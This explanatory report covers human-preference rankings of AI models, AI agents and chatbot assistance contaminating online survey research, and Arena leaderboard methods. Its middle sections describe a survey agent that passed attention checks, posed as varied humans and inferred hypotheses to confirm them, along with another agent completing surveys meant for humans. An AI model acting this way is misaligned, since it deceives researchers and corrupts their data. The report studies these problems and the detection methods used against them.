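Participants chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models side by side. Each message went to both models, and participants had to send at least three. The median conversation had six turns, and the task took about 15 minutes. Sending both models the same messages makes the conversations easier to compare but less natural, because a follow-up to one model's answer may not fit the other's.

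While people chatted, GPT-4o-mini checked for one-word messages and other signs of low effort. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received three warnings and had to leave. The rest then chose a winner or a tie on five questions. One was about the overall winner, and the other four were about reasoning and task performance, communication style, the flow of the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues derived these four from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities, many of which overlapped.

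An algorithm selected pairs of models whose result was hard to predict, since a contest between a very strong and a very weak model adds little information. To calculate the ranking, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per competitor, to allow for ties and differences between groups. For a given rater, the advantage of model *i* over model *j* is

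η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

Here θ is a model's general skill, and *u* is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The probabilities are then

P(*i* wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(*j* wins) = e^(−η) / Z, with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

The parameter ν measures how readily people declare a tie. When two models are evenly matched, η is 0, so a ν of 0.22 gives ties about 10% of the time and a ν of 3.7 about 65%. Petrova and colleagues then weighted the group adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data. A model's final score is its expected total from one contest with each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

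Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Many models further down were statistically indistinguishable.

Age changed the ranking most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people also chose a tie for overall winner more often (12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% in the youngest group).

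Chance probably accounts for some of this movement, because models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. It explains less well why age mattered more than politics or ethnicity, since the strata were of similar size. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have judged the models on different kinds of questions. This is plausible because Kirk and colleagues found some links in PRISM's data between people's backgrounds and the subjects they raised.

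The scoring also adds up separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, although these can interact. Petrova and colleagues found that tie rates for combinations of ethnicity and politics in the UK differed by up to 8.5 percentage points from what adding the effects would give. Some combinations were rare (Black supporters of Reform UK provided only 26 observations), so part of that difference may be noise.

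### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Suppose 60% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer model A to model B. If 80% of the sample is young, model A's overall share is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%

In a population divided equally between the two age groups, it is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%

Researchers can reweight the ratings by counting each younger rater as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a person and each older rater as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 people. This shrinks model A's lead over model B from 14 points to 5 without changing anyone's preference. If older people made up more than two-thirds of the population, model B would win.

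The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few older raters. With these weights, 1,000 raters give about the same precision as an unweighted sample of 640.

Weighting also assumes that the older people in the sample resemble those outside it. Cohen and colleagues cite a study in which older Mechanical Turk workers did better on reasoning and verbal fluency than older adults from a traditional study. If the older people on a marketplace are also unusually comfortable with technology, weighting increases the influence of an unusual group. If 35% of all older people actually preferred model A, rather than 45%, its share in the balanced population would be 47.5%, and it would lose.

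Weighting also cannot represent people who are absent from the sample. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the three crowdsourcing sites supplied only three participants aged 80 or over, while the three panels, which had more older members, supplied 94. HUMAINE has no participants from outside the UK and the US, so weighting cannot make its ranking global. Weighting does not correct careless answers or false ages either, and a large weight increases the error each one causes.

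Selection can even create a relationship that doesn't exist in the population, as Thompson and Pickett (2019) warn about online samples in criminology. If people join a marketplace either because they like AI or because they need money, members who don't need money will mostly be AI enthusiasts. Wealth and enthusiasm will then appear related among members, even if they are unrelated among people in general. Weighting by age or ethnicity wouldn't remove this pattern.

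Who takes part can change an experiment's result if people respond differently to the same treatment. Stagnaro and colleagues repeated two classic experiments in all nine of their samples. One tested whether people support more spending when a question mentions "the poor" instead of "welfare". According to a third party's summary of the paper, the average effect appeared in every sample, but differences by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative ones. Weighting recovered the average effect but not those differences. The other experiment, on how wording affects choices about risk, gave similar results in every group. An unrepresentative crowd may therefore be adequate for testing whether a chatbot changes people's minds, but misleading about which people it persuades.

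### When to ask experts

A general crowd is the right group to ask what the public finds pleasant, clear or persuasive, but a poor judge of whether an answer about medicine or law is correct. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that human raters give too little weight to factual errors and favour assertive answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in their ranking but 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks. The two rankings measure different things, so this gap doesn't show that either is wrong.

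Safety is a harder case. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of HUMAINE's comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or a chat about cooking or sport may have given participants nothing to judge. Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to bring out the relevant behaviour, such as requests for high-stakes advice. Experts would help in such scenarios if recognising a dangerous answer takes specialist knowledge, but they couldn't judge safety in conversations where it never comes up.

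According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), AI companies now tend to get much of their own data from specialised suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts. Experts cost more and are harder to find, so researchers can use a crowd to measure preferences and a smaller expert group to check the facts in the same answers.

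### Consent, pay and disclosure

Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics board approval, confirmed that participants were adults, and asked for their informed consent. They also gave everyone a short introduction to LLMs, since people can't meaningfully agree to talk to a system they don't understand. Free conversation adds a privacy risk, especially when researchers publish the transcripts. The researchers therefore told PRISM participants to leave names, addresses and other identifying details out of their personal profiles.

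PRISM and HUMAINE both paid £9 an hour, the rate Prolific recommended when HUMAINE ran. Participants earn less than the intended rate if a study takes longer than expected. Douglas and colleagues paid $0.96 for a survey they expected to take eight minutes, or $7.20 an hour. The median Prolific participant took 625 seconds and so earned about $5.50 an hour. Researchers can avoid underpaying participants by timing a pilot and paying a supplement if the full study runs longer.

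Low pay matters more when the work is someone's main income. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing*, Kauffman (2026) describes working full-time on Mechanical Turk from 2015, after illness meant she had to work from home. She writes that only a handful of institutions adopted fair-pay guidelines, and she rejects the argument that workers freely chose low pay, because she had no real alternative. Workers also had little protection when something went wrong. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that a suspected payment-system fault locked hundreds of workers out of their accounts in May 2024.

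Participants in PRISM and HUMAINE knew that they were talking to AI models. Participants in a live group experiment may not know, and telling them can change the behaviour under study, because people may argue or cooperate differently with a machine. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest alternative is feasible. The code forbids deception where researchers expect severe distress. Researchers who do deceive participants must explain the deception afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

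Researchers can often avoid deceiving participants by telling everyone beforehand that any partner may be a person or an AI model, and revealing which it was at the end. Participants then remain uncertain, though they may be more suspicious than they would be in ordinary life. If a study needs people to believe that their partner is human, the researchers have to justify that deception to an ethics board.

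## Are the participants' answers still their own?

Participants can also deceive researchers. A researcher who recruits online sees only what participants submit through the browser, and a chatbot may have written some or all of it. In studies of AI systems, a chatbot may therefore be rating other chatbots' answers, or people in the group assigned to work without AI may be using it anyway.

### Assistance, agents and bots

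With AI assistance, a person takes part but gets some answers from an AI tool, for example by pasting a question into ChatGPT. An autonomous survey agent completes the whole study without a person answering, reading the questions and clicking or typing the answers. Scripted bots, which are much older, fill in forms by fixed rules regardless of what the questions mean, so their answers tend to be inconsistent and easy to spot.

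*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link from an agent that operates in a recruitment marketplace with no human involvement. Operating in a marketplace is much harder, because the agent needs an account with a believable history.

AI can affect even the answers that participants write themselves. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) call this spillover in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. For example, a participant who suspects that their partner in a game is a machine may cooperate less, even if the partner is a person.

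### The dispute over survey agents

The current dispute began in November 2025, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Westwood (2025) built a survey agent and gave it a new demographic profile for each run. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Its answers also fitted its profiles. The agent named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when its profile described someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30.0% when it described someone who hadn't finished high school. With profiles of people over 65, the agent reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events.

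The agent could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and produce data that confirmed it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person, and called the threat "potentially existential". But he tested only what an agent can do, and acknowledged that nobody had precisely measured how often agents take part in real studies.

Rothschild and colleagues focus on that gap in their reply, arguing that passing the checks in one survey doesn't show that an agent can take part repeatedly in a managed panel without being detected. Marketplaces such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each account over time, check devices and look for unusual patterns across many studies. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from checking his results, but publishing it would have given fraudsters a working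 tool.

One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected the reply on 22 May 2026, and the authors then published it unchanged. Their distinction between passing a test and surviving in a marketplace is sound regardless of these ties. But the reply gives no data on how well the marketplaces' defences work, and outsiders can't easily test those defences.

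Agents are hard to recognise in data that researchers have already collected, as a related exchange shows. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets, partly because of the pattern of response times. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, objected that unusual response times don't imply bots. In their reply, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded that their markers couldn't establish that bots were present, but maintained that online studies remain vulnerable.

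### Counting the agents

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common AI agents are. They collected 5,200 responses in 13 samples from 10 platforms and ran them through an automated detector developed by Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The paper's abstract gives 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

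The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers ran three AI chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon and colleagues therefore think most of the flagged responses came from scripted bots. But the flagged responses would look the same if good AI agents had slipped past the detector, so what this result shows depends heavily on how well the detector works.

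In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples this small, the true error rate in either direction could be around 2%, which is higher than the rate of agents the study was trying to measure. The trial also covered only five agents, one of them built by Prolific. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the project, told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify its claims because Prolific hadn't made the detector available to outside researchers. He also pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the outcome. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has since cited the results in an open letter arguing that the threat is "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms researchers use.

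*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is a similar audit by university researchers, with published materials. The researchers put 12 detection tests into one survey and first gave it to 211 people in person to measure how often real people fail each test. Some of the tests turned out to be hard for humans. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and commercial agents often failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions did.

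Online, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. CloudResearch's Connect was at 10.8% and the Qualtrics panel at 19.6%. These rates aren't direct counts of agents, because some people fail too. If a share *a* of respondents are agents and all of them fail, the total failure rate is

*a* + 0.024(1 − *a*)

Solving for *a* gives about 3.7% on Prolific and 39.5% on Mechanical Turk. Even these figures may be too high, because people at home can paste text or look up answers, which people in a supervised room were less likely to do. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the audit, read it as evidence of "significant penetration" by AI bots on all the major platforms. The data don't establish this for Prolific, because the difference between Prolific and the in-person group wasn't statistically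 significant.

The two audits disagree about how common the problem is on most platforms, but both found that Mechanical Turk was far worse than the rest. Neither was designed to count people who write most of their answers themselves and ask a chatbot for help with a few.

### Observing assistance directly

Most estimates of AI assistance depend on participants' own reports or on software that infers it from their text or typing. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) instead compares people's ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records.

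The researchers started with 767 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study. Of these, 425 also provided their Prolific records, and 408 had usable data. Those 408 people made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of about 1,750 each.

For each submission, the researchers looked for messages the participant had sent to ChatGPT between starting and finishing the study. They found such messages for 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%. They then used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied or substantially contributed to an answer. The model classified 7,100 submissions this way, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The first author checked 100 of the submissions with messages by hand and agreed with the model's classification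 on 88. The model's errors have a limited effect on the estimate, because even if every message sent during the study had been a request for help, the rate would have been only 1.76%.

Of the 408 participants, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users (5%) accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each, while the other 387 people averaged fewer than seven. Without those 21, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%.

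Participants got help with more than essays. About 55% of assisted submissions included help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or preference, which a chatbot can't know. About 53% included help with a question that had a restricted answer, such as a rating or a multiple-choice question. Prolific's detector for AI assistance would miss help with restricted answers because it checks only open-ended questions. But in many submissions, people seem to have consulted ChatGPT only briefly, since 40% of the assisted ones contained a single exchange.

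Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost the same as the 99.7% for unassisted ones. The team also confirmed 61 cases in which participants used AI even though the study explicitly forbade it, and all 60 that had a payment decision were approved. Participants who used AI therefore ran little risk of losing their pay, though researchers may have noticed the AI use and left those answers out of the analysis.

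The sample limits how widely the 1% estimate applies. Selecting weekly ChatGPT users probably pushes the estimate up, while other features of the study push it down. The researchers saw only ChatGPT chats, although 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. The total also includes studies that participants abandoned or didn't qualify for, where they had fewer questions to get help with. People who rely heavily on AI to earn money may also be reluctant to share their chats. Donors who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who declined, but this comparison leaves out the 2,117 people who qualified for the original study and never completed a donation. Sehgal and colleagues say the net direction of the bias is uncertain.

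They also surveyed 2,500 Prolific members without selecting them for AI use. Some were asked directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The others took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit something without researchers knowing who did. Participants see a list of statements and report only how many are true for them. Some participants' lists also include the sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.50 without it and 1.64 with it, about 14% of people must have counted it. The survey's estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answers.

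Both figures are low compared with the 68.4% in the chat histories. About 63% of the surveyed members used ChatGPT weekly, so if these weekly users had behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole survey sample would have used it on a study at some point. The donors may have been unusual, or people may forget a single question they asked ChatGPT two years ago or not think of it as help.

### Why the estimates differ

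| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.00% on Prolific |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | People who say they have ever used AI on a study | 11–14% on Prolific |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | People in one survey who pasted text in a suspicious way or admitted using AI | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on Mechanical Turk |
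| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five tests for agents | 6.0% on Prolific, 41.0% on Mechanical Turk |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged by Prolific's detector for agents | 1% or less outside Mechanical Turk, 11–16% on it |

Part of the disagreement arises because some figures count people and others count submissions. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, two-thirds of people had used ChatGPT, yet 99% of submissions had no help from it, since each person made so many.

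The type of task matters too. *A Penny for Your Prompts*, by Xu and Malkin, used a survey about drones with several open-ended questions, which people can easily paste into a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues' total includes every kind of study, many of them probably quick sets of ratings. Lin (2026) notes in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that reported use of LLMs approaches one-third in text-heavy crowd work. In a 2024 study, roughly the same share of people said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer survey questions, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Zulkey, 2024).

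The sample in Xu and Malkin's main comparison was also small. Their 8% on Prolific was four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 19%. Across all three versions of the survey they ran on Prolific, they flagged five people out of 150, or 3.3%. That is much closer to Sehgal and colleagues' figure, although one of the versions asked people not to use AI.

Xu and Malkin also did not know for certain who had used AI. They flagged people who had copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who had pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted using AI. A single copy or paste is much weaker evidence, because it occurred in 30.7% of all responses. Rilla, Werner and colleagues recorded copying or pasting by 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot study, and this figure therefore calls for caution. Some of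 the text clearly came from a chatbot, but 45% is an upper limit on the AI use that the researchers could detect this way, rather than an estimate of AI use.

None of this explains away the result on Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin used the same survey and rules as on Prolific and flagged 41 of 49 people. The difference between the marketplaces is too large to be due to chance. Some of the admissions may have come from people who clicked at random, but Xu and Malkin would have had to discard those answers anyway.

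### What contaminated answers do to a result

Suppose a treatment changes people's answers by δ, and AI tools supply a share *c* of the answers in every group. If the treatment changes the AI answers by δ_AI, the measured effect is

(1 − *c*)δ + *c*δ_AI

If 10% of answers come from AI and don't respond to the treatment at all, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations becomes

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36

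*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026), which Sehgal and colleagues cite, reports a simulation with the same result. A study needs about 23% more participants to detect an effect of 0.36 as reliably as one of 0.40. At Sehgal and colleagues' rate of 1%, the effect would be 0.396, too close to 0.40 for almost any study to detect the difference. At the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, it would shrink to 0.07.

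The same dilution occurs in experiments on AI help when people in the control group secretly use a chatbot. If a chatbot improves people's work by 0.40 standard deviations and 10% of the control group also get the full benefit, the measured gain is again 0.36, so the researchers would underestimate how much AI helps.

Contamination can also inflate an effect. A chatbot that recognises what an experiment is about may respond more strongly than a person would, as Westwood's agent did when it inferred the hypothesis. If the treatment moves AI answers by 1.20 standard deviations, the measured effect is

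0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.48

An experiment can even show an effect that doesn't exist if more people use AI in one group than in the other. Suppose half of all people agree with a statement regardless of what they have read, while chatbots always agree with it. Because the treatment group has a long article to read, 15% of its members give the task to a chatbot, compared with 5% of the control group. Agreement will be 57.5% in the treatment group (0.85 × 50% + 15%) and 52.5% in the control group (0.95 × 50% + 5%). The researchers would report that the article raised agreement by five percentage points, although it changed nobody's mind.

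AI answers also bias simple averages, by an amount equal to the share of AI answers multiplied by the gap between AI and human answers. Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick in which a 4.4% rate of AI assistance inflates a result by 2.3 percentage points. For an average to shift that much, the AI and human answers would have to differ by about 52 points (2.3 ÷ 0.044). Such gaps are possible on a question that chatbots nearly always answer the same way, but they won't be typical.

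Zhang and colleagues found this kind of bias in their audit when they asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The average on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, far above the 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average. People who use AI may sincerely find it more acceptable, so some of the flagged ratings may be their own views. Either way, a researcher who kept those responses would have misjudged what the public thinks.

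### Cheap agents

Cost is one reason agents may still be rare. Zhang and colleagues commissioned an agent from a designer who knew all their tests and could practise on the survey. It passed every test it attempted, but each run lost money because it cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1. A run also took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes for people. Agents from designers who hadn't seen the tests failed every time.

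Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, examined whether this barrier will last. They compared nine agents, three of which consisted entirely of free software and models that anyone can download. On a suitable computer, these three cost only electricity to run. The other six cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The survey paid human participants £0.75, so several of the paid agents could also have earned their users a profit if undetected.

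Each of the nine agents completed the survey 40 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 3,242 people from Prolific. The free agents did about as well as the commercial ones. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine, so a researcher who relies on a single check may stop one kind of agent completely and let another through.

Open-text answers separated agents from people most clearly. Participants had to type five things they associated with artificial intelligence and explain how much they knew about it. The researchers converted these texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how far each agent's average was from the human average. The median distance was 21.1 for the free agents and 16.0 for the fully commercial ones. Distances were much smaller for timing, clicks and self-ratings, and the free agents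 took about as long as people to answer.

This is good evidence that text contains a useful signal, but it doesn't show that a researcher can identify one agent from one answer, because the distances are between averages. This type of distance also tends to grow with the number of values compared, and embeddings have hundreds, so the advantage of text over a single timing measure may be partly an artefact. The comparison covered one survey, and nobody had trained the agents to write like its participants.

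At present, the agents that cost almost nothing to run can be detected, and the one that escaped detection cost six times what it could earn. Tchernichovski and Jacoby don't find this reassuring, because the cost of running AI agents has fallen quickly.

### What countermeasures achieve

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific and had participants agree to the request, the number of people they flagged fell from four in 50 to none, though the difference could be due to chance. Rilla, Werner and colleagues cite an experiment on another task in which up to 24% of participants used an LLM despite such a request. But making the request takes almost no effort, and it also affects some AI agents. Xu and Malkin tried three commercial agents on their own survey. Google's Gemini always refused to complete it. Anthropic's Claude completed it in 17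 of 30 attempts, but in none of 30 when they added a request for answers from real people. Perplexity's agent still finished 7 of 30, though each time it declined to promise that it wouldn't use AI.

Blocking copy and paste may reduce LLM use, but it doesn't necessarily get participants to do the work themselves. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk still used an LLM with the block in place, well below the 83.7% they had flagged without it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had to use a different detection method. They also found that 29.4% of participants gave useless answers despite the block, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

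Records of how people type were the most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests. They caught every commercial agent given simple instructions and flagged none of the people in the in-person group. Other tests found further suspicious responses, so the researchers recommend combining several tests and changing them often. Hidden instructions that only software will read can also expose agents. Rilla, Werner and colleagues used them in a study on Prolific, and 1.6% of participants included the irrelevant word that the hidden text asked for.

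Ordinary quality checks still help in some cases. In Xu and Malkin's data, only 67.4% of suspected LLM users answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Chatbots answer such questions easily, so those who got it wrong had probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them. Unusually fast completion was a poor warning sign, because suspected LLM users took a median of about 10 minutes and everyone else took about 6, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

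All these tests produce false alarms, and when AI use is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, and a test catches all of them but also flags 2.4% of people, the rate Zhang and colleagues found for their five tests when people took them in person. The test will flag 10 agents and about 24 people. If the researcher withholds pay from everyone flagged, more than two honest participants will lose their pay for each agent caught. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected them. Researchers can report the results with and without the suspicious responses, using a rule fixed in advance. They also need to check whether the rule removes more people from one condition than another, since that would bias the comparison just as uneven dropout does.

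Marketplaces, unlike individual researchers, can follow the same person across many studies. Because a few workers account for most of the assistance, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that marketplaces combine warning signs from different studies and vet workers as well as their responses. Removing the right 5% of workers from their sample would have eliminated almost two-thirds of the assisted submissions. But the researchers identified those workers from private chat histories, which marketplaces don't have.

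Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect a shift towards physical proof that a person is present, such as video monitoring or eye tracking. These methods are harder to fool than a typing test, but they require much more surveillance. Online recruitment was especially valuable for reaching undocumented workers, political minorities and other people with reason to avoid a registry, and they would be among the most likely to refuse such monitoring. A marketplace could end up with participants who are certainly human but less representative of the population researchers want to study.

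## How do public voting sites rank AI models, and how reliable are the rankings?

Visitors to voting sites are not paid, so they have little reason to let a chatbot vote for them. But a high rank can bring a developer publicity and customers, so other people may have a reason to interfere with the results.

The best-known voting site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and in January 2026 the company behind it shortened the name to Arena.

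### From a question to a vote

In Battle Mode, the main way to vote, a visitor types a question or task and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. Follow-up messages go to the same pair. The visitor then picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site reveals the names (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). Arena counts a vote towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names, which keeps opinions about Google or OpenAI from affecting the result.

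Visitors ask whatever they like, and LMArena reported in 2025 that about 70% of each month's prompts were new. Developers therefore can't prepare by memorising answers, as they could for a fixed benchmark, but they can still learn what kinds of answers visitors like.

### How votes become scores

A model's share of wins depends on its opponents, so Arena doesn't rank models by that share alone. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which HUMAINE also used in an extended form. Each model has a score *R*, and the expected result depends only on the difference between two scores:

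P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

The scale comes from Elo, the rating system for chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

To fit the scores, software searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With only two models, the answer is simple:

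gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

If one model beats another in 64 of 100 battles and loses the other 36, its score is 100 points higher. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties count as 60 wins and 40 losses, a gap of 70 points. Leaving out the ties would give a gap of 89 points. With hundreds of models, the software fits all the scores together, so a win over a strong opponent raises a score more than a win over a weak one.

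Adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction, so Arena has to fix one model's score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena gave an older model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a score of 1,114 and measured the others against it.

The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. The prediction assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. If A is best at coding and C is best at poetry, the result will depend on what visitors ask.

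### How precise are the scores?

If a model has *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score is about 347/√*n* points, and the 95% margin of error is about 680/√*n*. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy on testing and ranking, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking. With 1,000 votes, the margin is about ±22 points.

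Published margins are close to this estimate. On 5 December 2025, the leading model in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the ranking for text conversations, had 1,491 points with a margin of ±7 from 13,801 votes. Its true rank could have been first or second. Later that month, a Baidu model led one of the smaller categories with 1,503 points from only 179 votes. LMArena gave it a margin of ±47 and a possible rank from 1st to 38th.

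Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. The 15th model was 34 points behind the leader, so the leader should beat it only about 55% of the time. Many people would struggle to notice this difference in everyday use, although it may be larger for some tasks.

In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, but its text ranking in November used only 9,241,799 votes. Filters explain little of the difference. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 the filters removed about 10% of votes for repetitive prompts and less than 4% for attempts to find out a model's name. At those rates, the 9.2 million votes would have been about 10.7 million before filtering.

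Most of the other 71 million votes were probably never part of the text ranking. Arena has separate rankings for images, video, coding, search and documents. It has also collected votes in chats where visitors can see the models' names, and LMArena said in 2025 that these votes didn't count towards any ranking. The smaller total is therefore the relevant one for judging the text scores.

The published margins of error cover only chance variation in the votes, and more votes can't correct for unusual visitors or dishonest voting. Scores can also shift when the questions change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. These chats involve longer prompts, harder questions and more coding, so a model that codes well could have gained points without changing.

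### Correcting for length and style

Visitors may prefer a long, neatly formatted answer even if it contains nothing extra. Arena's correction, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ + βx)/400))

Here *x* is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer one is, and β is the number of points each unit of difference is worth. Because a model's answers vary in length, the software can estimate β and the scores together from the votes. The corrected scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

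Suppose one of two otherwise equal models writes longer answers and wins 60% of their battles. Without the correction for length, it would lead by 70 points. If votes across the site show that the extra length adds 70 points, the corrected scores will be equal. But a longer answer may also win because it explains more, so the correction can remove credit for useful detail as well as padding.

The effect of style also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, so it made the uncorrected scores the default for its search ranking. In May 2026, it used the same technique to correct two other biases in the converted chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been chatting with.

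### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, published rules for such tests in March 2024. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that private testing had distorted the ranking. They analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer could see the results of all its tests and publish only the best.

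Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. Cohere began the study after its own model seemed to appear in too few battles. The researchers therefore have a stake in the outcome, but readers can check much of their argument with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,400 and a standard error of 10 points. By luck, some will score above 1,400 and others below. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will on average score

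1,400 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1,415

The developer would gain about 15 points without improving anything. In the November 2026 ranking, 15 points separated first place from third. With 27 equally good variants, the average gain would be about 20 points.

This bias shrinks as new votes come in. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. If the best variant then collects 12,000 more, and its score uses both old and new votes, the expected bias falls from 15 points to about 1.4. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the same point and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation used here gives about 14, so LMArena's estimate is plausible. LMArena also objects that a plot showing gains of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

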